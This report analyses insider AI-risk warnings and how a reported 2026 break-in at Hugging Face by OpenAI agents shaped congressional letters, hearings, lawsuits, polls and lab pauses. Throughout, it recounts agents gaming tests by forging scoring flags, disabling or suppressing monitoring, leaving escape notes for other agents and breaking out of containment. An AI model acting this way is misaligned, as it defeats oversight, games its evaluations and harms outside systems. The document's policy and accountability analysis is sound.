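AI lab employees who hold shares in the company have a financial reason to reassure the public, so their warnings that the company is reckless deserve more weight than their praise. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which is very good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that his forecasts are accurate, since sincere people are often wrong.

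Equity can also explain why people say nothing. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the company had tied departing employees' shares to their silence since at least 2019. Readers can therefore conclude almost nothing from the lack of public criticism by people who left OpenAI between then and May 2024.

A former employee's new job can change their interests. Someone who joins a rival lab may gain if customers lose confidence in the old one, and someone who joins a safety nonprofit depends on donors who think AI is dangerous. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, so public alarm helps him more now than when he resigned. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, estimates in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, or possibly more. Marcus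 has interests of his own, including a newsletter and a long public record of scepticism.

Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check their evidence more closely, but it does not refute the evidence. Marcus disagrees with Jacob Coxon about extinction but defends him against people who spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Even if true, neither charge would have shown whether Coxon was right about his colleagues.

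Evaluators have tried to remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. METR doesn't charge labs for its evaluations, and says on its donation page that it can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. It does accept free access to models. Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes with the labs for researchers. An evaluator's staff may therefore have friends at the lab they are judging and could apply for a job there.

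METR has admitted that its need for good relations with labs affected some of its drafting decisions in the Hugging Face investigation. This makes METR more likely to be too gentle than too harsh, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its compliments. The lab being evaluated may also benefit simply from having let evaluators in. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

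Late disclosure makes a conflict look worse. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) recounts how Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, revealed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had supported its mathematics test FrontierMath. Although the funding did not make the test's problems any easier, people who had trusted its results had to wonder what else they had not been told, and some accused Epoch of impropriety.

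The labs can profit from both alarm and reassurance. A model that seems frightening also seems powerful, which may attract investors, and a safe model attracts customers. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* points out that companies calling for more government responsibility often also want a huge expansion of data centres. Actions that require a sacrifice from a lab are more informative than its statements. In September, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times. That promise required no sacrifice unless the rivals agreed, whereas pausing a training run would have required one immediately.

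### Can anyone disprove a warning of extinction?

Critics quoted by Financial Express call the warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that AI researchers attach probabilities to events they have no framework for.

This is partly right. The claim that AI "could" kill everyone by a certain date is compatible with everyone surviving. Hubinger's estimate is also hard to test. If the true chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, compared with 99% if the true chance is 1%. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1, as little as the second insider added in the example.

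But the same is true of reassurance. Only that catastrophe could refute Marcus's prediction that AI won't kill all humans by 2030, so the objection is no reason to prefer his forecast to Hubinger's. Governments also prepare for nuclear accidents that have never happened, and engineers estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

AI researchers have no comparable failure rates for extinction, so a figure such as 10% deserves little weight as a measurement. It mostly reflects how worried the speaker is. The argument behind the figure may still contain testable steps. For example, a forecaster might expect agents to get better at evading monitors, and evaluators can measure whether they do. The forecast deserves more attention if the forecaster says in advance which results would change their mind.

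Marcus makes a better objection when he asks how a hostile and extremely intelligent machine would kill every person on Earth. He says he has never seen a sophisticated answer. Here he identifies a specific missing step, which someone could try to supply.

Jones instead argues from past failures, listing predictions by technology executives that did not come true, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. Those mistakes are a good reason to distrust the people who made them, but they are little evidence about a different person's claim about AI. Jones also includes loss of control among the fears that have not come true. He was writing in October 2026, three months after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so this can be true only if he meant something much larger.

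### Do the warnings serve as marketing?

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they are presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, partly because the public assumes that the people who build a technology must understand it best.

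Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Someone running a marketing stunt would say the same, so his denial proves little. Private messages are better evidence because employees have little reason to advertise to one another. New York Times reporters saw a group chat in which an Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said publicly that concern generally rises with seniority, but senior staff presumably also own more shares.

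A sincere warning can still help sell a product. Marcus believes that many people at the labs are genuinely afraid and that their warnings have made the companies richer. The objection that these warnings are marketing is therefore stronger as a claim about their effects than as a claim about motives, and it can't show that a warning is false.

It also fits the claim that a model is too powerful to release, which flatters the company that built it, better than the claim that managers ignored an alarm. Mills's sources made both kinds of claim, including complaints from several employees that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. IBTimes UK cites a Yahoo Finance report that Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time on the morning the article appeared. Nobody has shown that the article caused the fall, but the timing is some evidence against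 the view that alarm always raises a lab's value.

Readers can reasonably discount a shareholder's vague remarks about how powerful a model is, but they should not discount a dated allegation about a safety test as heavily.

### Coxon's posts and the METR report

Coxon's posts make two claims: that his colleagues sincerely fear AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, and that it could in fact do so. Marcus accepts that Coxon was in a position to know what his colleagues think, but not whether they are right. Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon by describing their own beliefs, which they know firsthand, and the group chat is a kind of written evidence. All of this comes from Anthropic, but Marcus adds that OpenAI's chief scientist has said something similar. Coxon gave up his job to speak and gained a very large audience. A reader can be nearly certain that many people at the labs think AI could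 kill everyone, but less certain that most of them expect it by 2030, which a survey could settle. Coxon's having worked at Anthropic adds little support to the forecast itself, and readers who doubted it before his posts have no strong reason to change their minds.

In the METR report, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This is an interpretation, and outsiders can't read most of the transcripts behind it, but it rests partly on something the agents did. They had little reason to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful hack, for any of their tasks. One agent then obtained a real flag and confirmed that it matched the generated one.

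OpenAI's partial agreement adds little independent support, because its own report drew on the same investigation. The investigators' interests are more useful evidence, because METR wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI, yet the conclusion contradicted what the company had told the public in July. A reader can accept the conclusion with fair confidence, while allowing that some of the 700 attackers may have had other reasons.

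## How disclosures and expert reports reach legislators and regulators

Legislators and regulators read the same investigations and resignation posts as everyone else, but they can also demand a company's records, sue it or change the law. It is easy to give outsiders too much credit for these decisions, because an official who acts after a report appears may have been going to act anyway. It helps to separate four grades of influence:

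1. Citation: an official document cites the commentary.
2. Testimony: officials call its author to testify.
3. Adoption: a law adopts what the author proposed.
4. Decisive influence: an official act would not have happened without the commentary.

Anyone can check citation, testimony and adoption in public documents, but decisive influence is a judgement about what officials would otherwise have done. It is more likely if they relied on facts that only the outsider could supply, and less likely if they had already begun to act or if the company's own admissions gave them enough reason to. The grades also don't measure how much the official act achieved, since an outsider can decisively influence a letter that the company is free to ignore.

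### The first letters from the House

Members of Congress recognized that the attack on Hugging Face mattered without needing experts to tell them. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's admission, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Sam Altman for a briefing. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI at about the same time. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe.

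On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent Altman a letter with 23 questions (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). METR and Redwood Research did not publish their investigation until 16 days later, so the members relied on OpenAI, Hugging Face and the press. They cited Reuters for the claims that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints.

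This way of counting can miss influence. In one question, the members asked about OpenAI's release of a model in February without certain safeguards, which the Midas Project had criticised at the time. They may well have got the argument from the group or from coverage of it, but they did not name the group, so the case gets no grade.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to its presentation at the Black Hat conference, its own account of the attack, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports from two other companies. Two days later, Rep. Casar called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter, which his office released. He argued that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also pointed out that the investigators could not examine the agents' use of message boards in May or the break-in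 at OpenAI after 13 July.

Casar took those gaps from the METR report, which OpenAI was using for the opposite purpose. The investigators' list of what they could not examine was about as useful to him as their findings. He listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told law enforcement about the attack. METR influenced this letter by being cited in it. Casar would probably have written again without the report, because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

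### Senator Blumenthal's letter

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, sent Altman seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. Footnotes in the letter, published by Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), show where the questions came from. He cited METR's report for the agents' efforts to avoid detection, and *The New York Times* for the terms OpenAI had set for the investigation. He also cited the researchers who had found agents' posts on a German website, and posts on X by Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, and Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood. For one question he quoted an OpenAI employee, citing an article in *Time*.

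| Source | Claim Blumenthal took from it | What he asked OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee in *Time* | Related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company | List every incident in which agents escaped containment |
| *The New York Times* | OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside investigation | Did it refuse the investigators anything, and why did it limit the dates? |
| German website findings | Agents posted nearly 20,000 messages, and OpenAI seems to have known by June | Which other sites did agents use, when did OpenAI find out, and why did it not disclose this? |
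| Korbak's post | GPT-6 Astra is "less monitorable" | Why release it weeks after the attack? |
| Shlegeris's post | Technical changes to Astra could make future investigations harder | How has OpenAI assessed the effect of those changes on oversight? |

In his last question, Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had informed the safety committee that advises its board, and whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations.

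OpenAI had not volunteered most of this information. Without the researchers and reporters, Blumenthal could not have asked about the German website or known that OpenAI had limited the investigation. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), presents the letter as a response to new reporting. This is the best case for decisive influence in 2026, but the letter was a modest step because Blumenthal, as a member of the minority party, could not issue a subpoena on his own.

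Blumenthal also restated some of the claims less accurately. He wrote that OpenAI had given the investigators data on a single week. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they read came from its last week. He wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra to be "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring", which goes further than saying that people can learn less from its written reasoning. Such mistakes matter because a company can correct them and leave the rest of the question unanswered.

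OpenAI dismissed Korbak about three weeks after the letter, but no public evidence connects his dismissal with Blumenthal's use of his post.

### Senator Hawley's investigation

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, also wrote to Altman on 9 September. He opened a formal investigation and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. His six-page letter requested source code, activity logs, internal messages and OpenAI's agreements with its outside investigators, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

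Hawley cited the METR report for the number of agents and messages, and complained that the investigators had been unable to question the prototype behind 95% of the attack activity. But his most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The evidence for this was in OpenAI's own report. METR and Redwood could not have supplied it, because their agreement with OpenAI kept the company's decisions out of scope. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley wrote that he was opening the investigation in response to OpenAI's report. METR therefore influenced the investigation through Hawley's citation of its work. OpenAI might have admitted less if outsiders had not also been about to publish, but nobody has shown this.

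Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a weaker connection with the investigation. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also responding to his posts of 8 September. Hawley cited warnings from three Anthropic researchers who that week had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. However, Hawley's staff had probably drafted most of the six-page letter about the Hugging Face attack before Coxon posted anything.

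That week Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked OpenAI to share information about its models' risks with federal cybersecurity agencies. An OpenAI spokesperson answered him and Hawley through the press, saying the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither OpenAI nor the senators appear to have published a point-by-point reply to Hawley's letter or Blumenthal's.

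### What the witnesses asked for

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, and Hawley said Altman had declined to appear. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Private meetings may inform the members who attend, but they don't put Altman's answers on the public record.

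The five witnesses who did appear made quite different requests.

| Witness | Position | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR | More public information about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Head of Apollo Research | Compulsory embedded evaluations during development and internal use; preservation of models' chain of thought |
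| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project, formerly of OpenAI | Far more transparency; less computing power for automating AI research |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | Strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of Dragos, an industrial security firm | Updated law on sharing information about cyberattacks; a clearer federal contact for companies under attack |

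Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators they needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He mostly described what his colleagues had found at OpenAI. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports Painter's figure of about 10,000 agents launched in the cybersecurity test, so only about 12% joined the message board.

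Kokotajlo (2026) testified mainly as a forecaster. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their computing power on AI research and development, and proposed cutting that share to, for example, 10%. He also criticised OpenAI for letting METR examine only one of several incidents, which he compared to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

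Evidence from METR, Apollo and Kokotajlo reached senators as testimony, but a chairman may already agree with the witnesses he invites. The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability, which would not require anyone to prove recklessness. Blumenthal urged support for another bill, which he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025, to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. The attack and the expert reports gave both senators better arguments for policies they already favoured.

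Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans worried more about falling behind China. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, writes that several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Witnesses can also have a stake in the policies they discuss. Apollo would probably get more work if Congress made embedded evaluations compulsory, and OpenAI chose it for one less than seven weeks after Hobbhahn testified. That doesn't make Hobbhahn wrong about the value of these evaluations, but senators could have asked him what an evaluator should do when a lab refuses it access.

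### Hearings elsewhere

Senators also invited experts to speak in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes plans for an hour-long session on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack at OpenAI. A private briefing is similar to testimony, except that the public can't check what the experts tell the senators.

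On 5 October, Coxon, Kokotajlo and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner testified before the New York City Council, less than four weeks after Coxon's post on X. The council has little say over how a lab in California trains its models, but it can set conditions on the AI that the city buys.

In Britain that autumn, a House of Commons committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI's representative presented the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that the company takes safety seriously. MPs can challenge such a statement much more effectively if they have read an outsider's account of the company. The session can't be used to assess any outside critic, since only the companies' representatives are known to have given evidence.

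### Taking OpenAI to court

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke the state's computer access law. LASST is seeking an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but no damages. Liu reports that OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

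LASST's lawsuit could help outsiders learn what OpenAI kept out of METR and Redwood's investigation, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. But LASST first has to persuade the court that it may sue over an attack on someone else's computers. The suit has no grade yet because a private group's complaint is not an official act. If a judge granted the order relying on the METR report, that would earn at least the grade "citation".

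LASST is also among the lawyers for a second case, which four advocacy groups brought on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on press coverage for several of its examples, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. It also mentions reports of "thousands" of autonomous attacks and similar events, a count that doesn't separate the attacks from the other events.

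The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is in a much stronger position. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. On 16 November he sued, asking the court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes, and take away any profits from it. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court treated each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. The state may count violations in ways that would produce a far larger sum, but court-ordered changes probably matter more for a company of OpenAI's size.

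OpenAI itself gave the state that count, although Casar had asked for a similar one in August and not received it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also relies on an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The complaint's count of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's, so the investigators probably contributed to it. The lawsuit seems to rest mainly on the company's own admissions, and the public evidence doesn't support a grade above citation.

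Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. An insider who could identify one of the 80 events by date might affect this case more than many public letters would.

### From the insiders of 2024 to California's SB 53

Outsiders' clearest success in changing the law came before the Hugging Face attack. On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at AI companies or helped to govern one. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recommended transparency rules, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

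Insiders testified at a Senate hearing, but Congress passed no law in response. California's legislature had already passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and let employees report dangers. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had publicly supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill 12 days after the hearing, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

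Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report in June 2025, they recommended that labs disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.

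State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, put whistleblower protections into a new bill, SB 53, before the experts published anything. After their final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year earlier, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

Legislators named the expert group in the opening findings of SB 53 and adopted some of its report's recommendations. The law also includes some of the protection that the insiders who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had been asking for since June 2024, but it covers only some employees and does not protect disclosures to the public. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill and did not include the legal protection for outside researchers that the experts had recommended.

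Newsom may have signed SB 53 because of the expert report. He had rejected an earlier bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, and experts he had chosen recommended the main elements of SB 53. But SB 53 also lacked the parts of SB 1047 that the industry had most disliked, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, so he might have signed it without any report.

### Official acts with other causes

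As far as anyone can show, whistleblowers and outside experts had little or no influence on several official responses in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in late September that it was investigating the AI industry. According to press reports, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, neither METR's report nor Coxon's resignation could have caused it. Earlier warnings might have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did, so this report gives the inquiry no grade.

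Australian officials began an inquiry after OpenAI notified them that its agents had gained access to government websites. This case also gets no grade, because the company supplied the information itself. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, and it might have searched less thoroughly without outside pressure. It also had ordinary legal reasons to tell a government about a breach.

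The White House accord of 29 September includes a promise of independent audits, which outside experts had long wanted. It isn't a law, so it doesn't count as adoption. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, Mowshowitz nevertheless considers it real progress.

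The companies' executives seem to have influenced the accord more than their critics did. Mowshowitz writes that Trump invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a private dinner shortly before the accord. Amodei had publicly proposed embedded evaluators that month, so he may have brought the president an idea that critics shared. Independent evaluators had less access and could not make the signatories accept stricter terms.

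The strongest evidence against the influence of whistleblowers is that Congress had still not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by the start of December 2026, two and a half years after insiders began asking for such protection. The bill has sponsors from both parties, costs the government little, and does not restrict what labs may build. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was enough to get it passed, so more ambitious proposals, such as Kokotajlo's limit on computing power, look much less likely to succeed. Congress may still adopt the protections by adding them to the annual defence bill.

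### The incoming Congress

The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Casar and Blumenthal will then be in the majority party, which chooses committee chairs, and a chair can usually get a subpoena issued if a company doesn't answer. Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they want to examine whether AI companies disclose their safety incidents, which several of Casar's and Blumenthal's questions were about.

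It is unclear how much of this will happen. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their powers. AI safety will also have to compete for hearings with a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China.

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents and report its findings to Congress. George Whitesides, one of its three chairs, had signed Casar's letter in August. The caucus could give evaluators a regular route to legislators, who now tend to call on them only after something has gone wrong. But a caucus is informal and can't compel a lab to provide anything.

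The witnesses' proposals are most likely to become law through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting. Her version would reportedly expand the reporting of safety incidents, as Painter asked. It would also reportedly require audits and disclosure when labs use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, the practice that most worries Kokotajlo. If the bill passed, Congress would clearly have adopted proposals from the witnesses. Democrats would still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the signature of a president who has argued against regulating AI.

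Even then, experts might not deserve most of the credit. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. A member of Congress who votes for audits in 2027 could be influenced by the METR report or just by the poll.

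## Effects on public debate and on the labs' conduct

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts of 8 September 2026 reached far more people than earlier warnings from AI staff, and polls later that month found that most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. But he posted seven weeks after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face and four days before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. That makes it hard to tell how much his posts added to the public's worry or the labs' later caution.

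### How Coxon's posts spread

The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) puts the audience at more than 90 million within 24 hours and 171 million in all. These are X's own counts of views, and one person can account for several, so the audience was smaller. A view also doesn't mean the person read to the end.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. Preparation partly explains it. Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the posts in advance, revised them several times with a friend, and hoped they would go a little viral. He says he asked only about ten people to share them. Daniel Kokotajlo shared them with some 50,000 followers within ten minutes. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that staff at the labs, including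 senior scientists at rival companies, then publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face probably also helped the warning spread, because it had given readers a real case of agents out of control.

Coxon may have had professional help as well. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, which found that the communications firm DEY. had been arranging interviews for him. DEY. has worked for prominent AI safety advocates. Pirate Wires saw an email about booking him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his posts. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third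 parties on his campaign, he replied, "Not at all." If the firm became involved only after the posts had spread, his answer may have been true of the posts but not of the interviews.

His use of a publicist is irrelevant to whether he described his colleagues' beliefs correctly. He also gave up his equity to speak. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of it would have vested.

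### What the polls measured

Before they had heard of Coxon, many Americans already believed that AI could end humanity. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

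Several pollsters asked about AI in September. The table takes the Politico survey from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the Reuters and Ipsos survey from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the Opinium survey from LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. It also includes Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

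| Poll | Date and sample | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults, online | 48% would pause development to reduce the risks; 31% would continue | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 US adults, online | 39% think AI has a negative effect on society | 36% in August |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September; US adults | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | Little changed since March |
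| YouGov | September; US adults | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives worry that AI will end humanity | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| Opinium | September; UK adults | Almost one in four have stopped using AI or use it less because of the warnings | – |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll has the most useful comparison because its two results are only a few weeks apart. But if the August sample was about as large as the other, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points, so the 3-point rise may not reflect a real change in opinion. Quinnipiac found almost no change over six months that included both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's posts. Liberals became much more worried between 2023 and 2026, but YouGov (2025) found that concern was already growing that year.

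None of these polls can separate Coxon's effect from the executives'. Even Politico's poll began a day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay. Reuters and Ipsos asked people whether they had been following news about AI companies' calls for a slowdown, not news about Coxon, and 69% said they had. A pollster could have separated the two effects by asking the same people the same question on 7, 10 and 14 September.

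The wording of a question also affects the result. Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, explains that the option to pause described AI as already advanced enough, so someone content with today's chatbots could have picked it without fearing AI. Between 45 and 51% chose it in each of the six countries surveyed. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and 77% of Americans wanted to slow AI or stop it until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

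Only Opinium's result is about behaviour, but people often misjudge how much they use a product and why, so the companies' usage figures would be better evidence.

### AI in the November election

Exit polls for the midterm elections of 3 November seem to show that AI mattered a great deal to voters, though reports differ on whether one result covers AI or only data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports NBC's finding that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the same result for data centres alone, with 23% of voters calling them crucial and another 33% a major factor.

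The difference matters because people oppose data centres for many reasons. Voters who blamed data centres for higher electricity bills could have given NBC the same answer as voters who feared extinction. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fears of losing their jobs and paying more for energy. He did not mention agents escaping from labs, although his group works on AI safety.

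Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. But data centres were not the top issue in CBS's exit poll, and in a pre-election survey of Wisconsin voters they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

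A legislator can conclude from these results that supporting a new data centre is politically risky. The results are weak evidence of whether voters want independent audits of AI labs or legal protection for whistleblowers. Quinnipiac's September poll is better evidence, because it found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. It did not show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

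### What the labs changed, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious during 2026, and much of the change came before Coxon's posts. PBS reports that both companies announced pauses in some evaluations when they disclosed their agents' break-ins that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe further pauses in August.

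| Date in 2026 | Step | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Both companies pause some evaluations to add monitoring and other safeguards | They found that their agents had broken into outside systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | It was still investigating the Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | It had published its own three incidents |
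| Week of 8 September | Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff that the company may slow down | METR and OpenAI had published their reports, and Coxon resigned |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the whole industry to pace itself | Coxon's posts had spread |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent had escaped its test environment on 20 September |
| By 24 November | OpenAI adopts safety requirements that could slow its releases | Axios was preparing its article on employees' fears |

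A critic deserves the most credit for a change when the lab had resisted it, the change matches what the critic asked for, and no incident or legal demand explains it better. OpenAI's 2024 decision to stop threatening former employees' equity meets this standard well, because only press reports had pressured the company to make it.

The pauses of July and August came just after the labs had lost control of their own agents, which was reason enough to stop. State attorneys general had also told OpenAI to halt the tests behind the attack. Outside critics may have made the pauses longer or more public, but there is no evidence of this. The pause in late September also followed a failure inside OpenAI, though the Associated Press connected it with agents' earlier probing of US government websites.

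Coxon is more likely to have influenced what executives said. Besides Altman's remarks to his staff that week, Mint reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the companies agreed on common safety standards. Amodei's essay followed, and Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported it.

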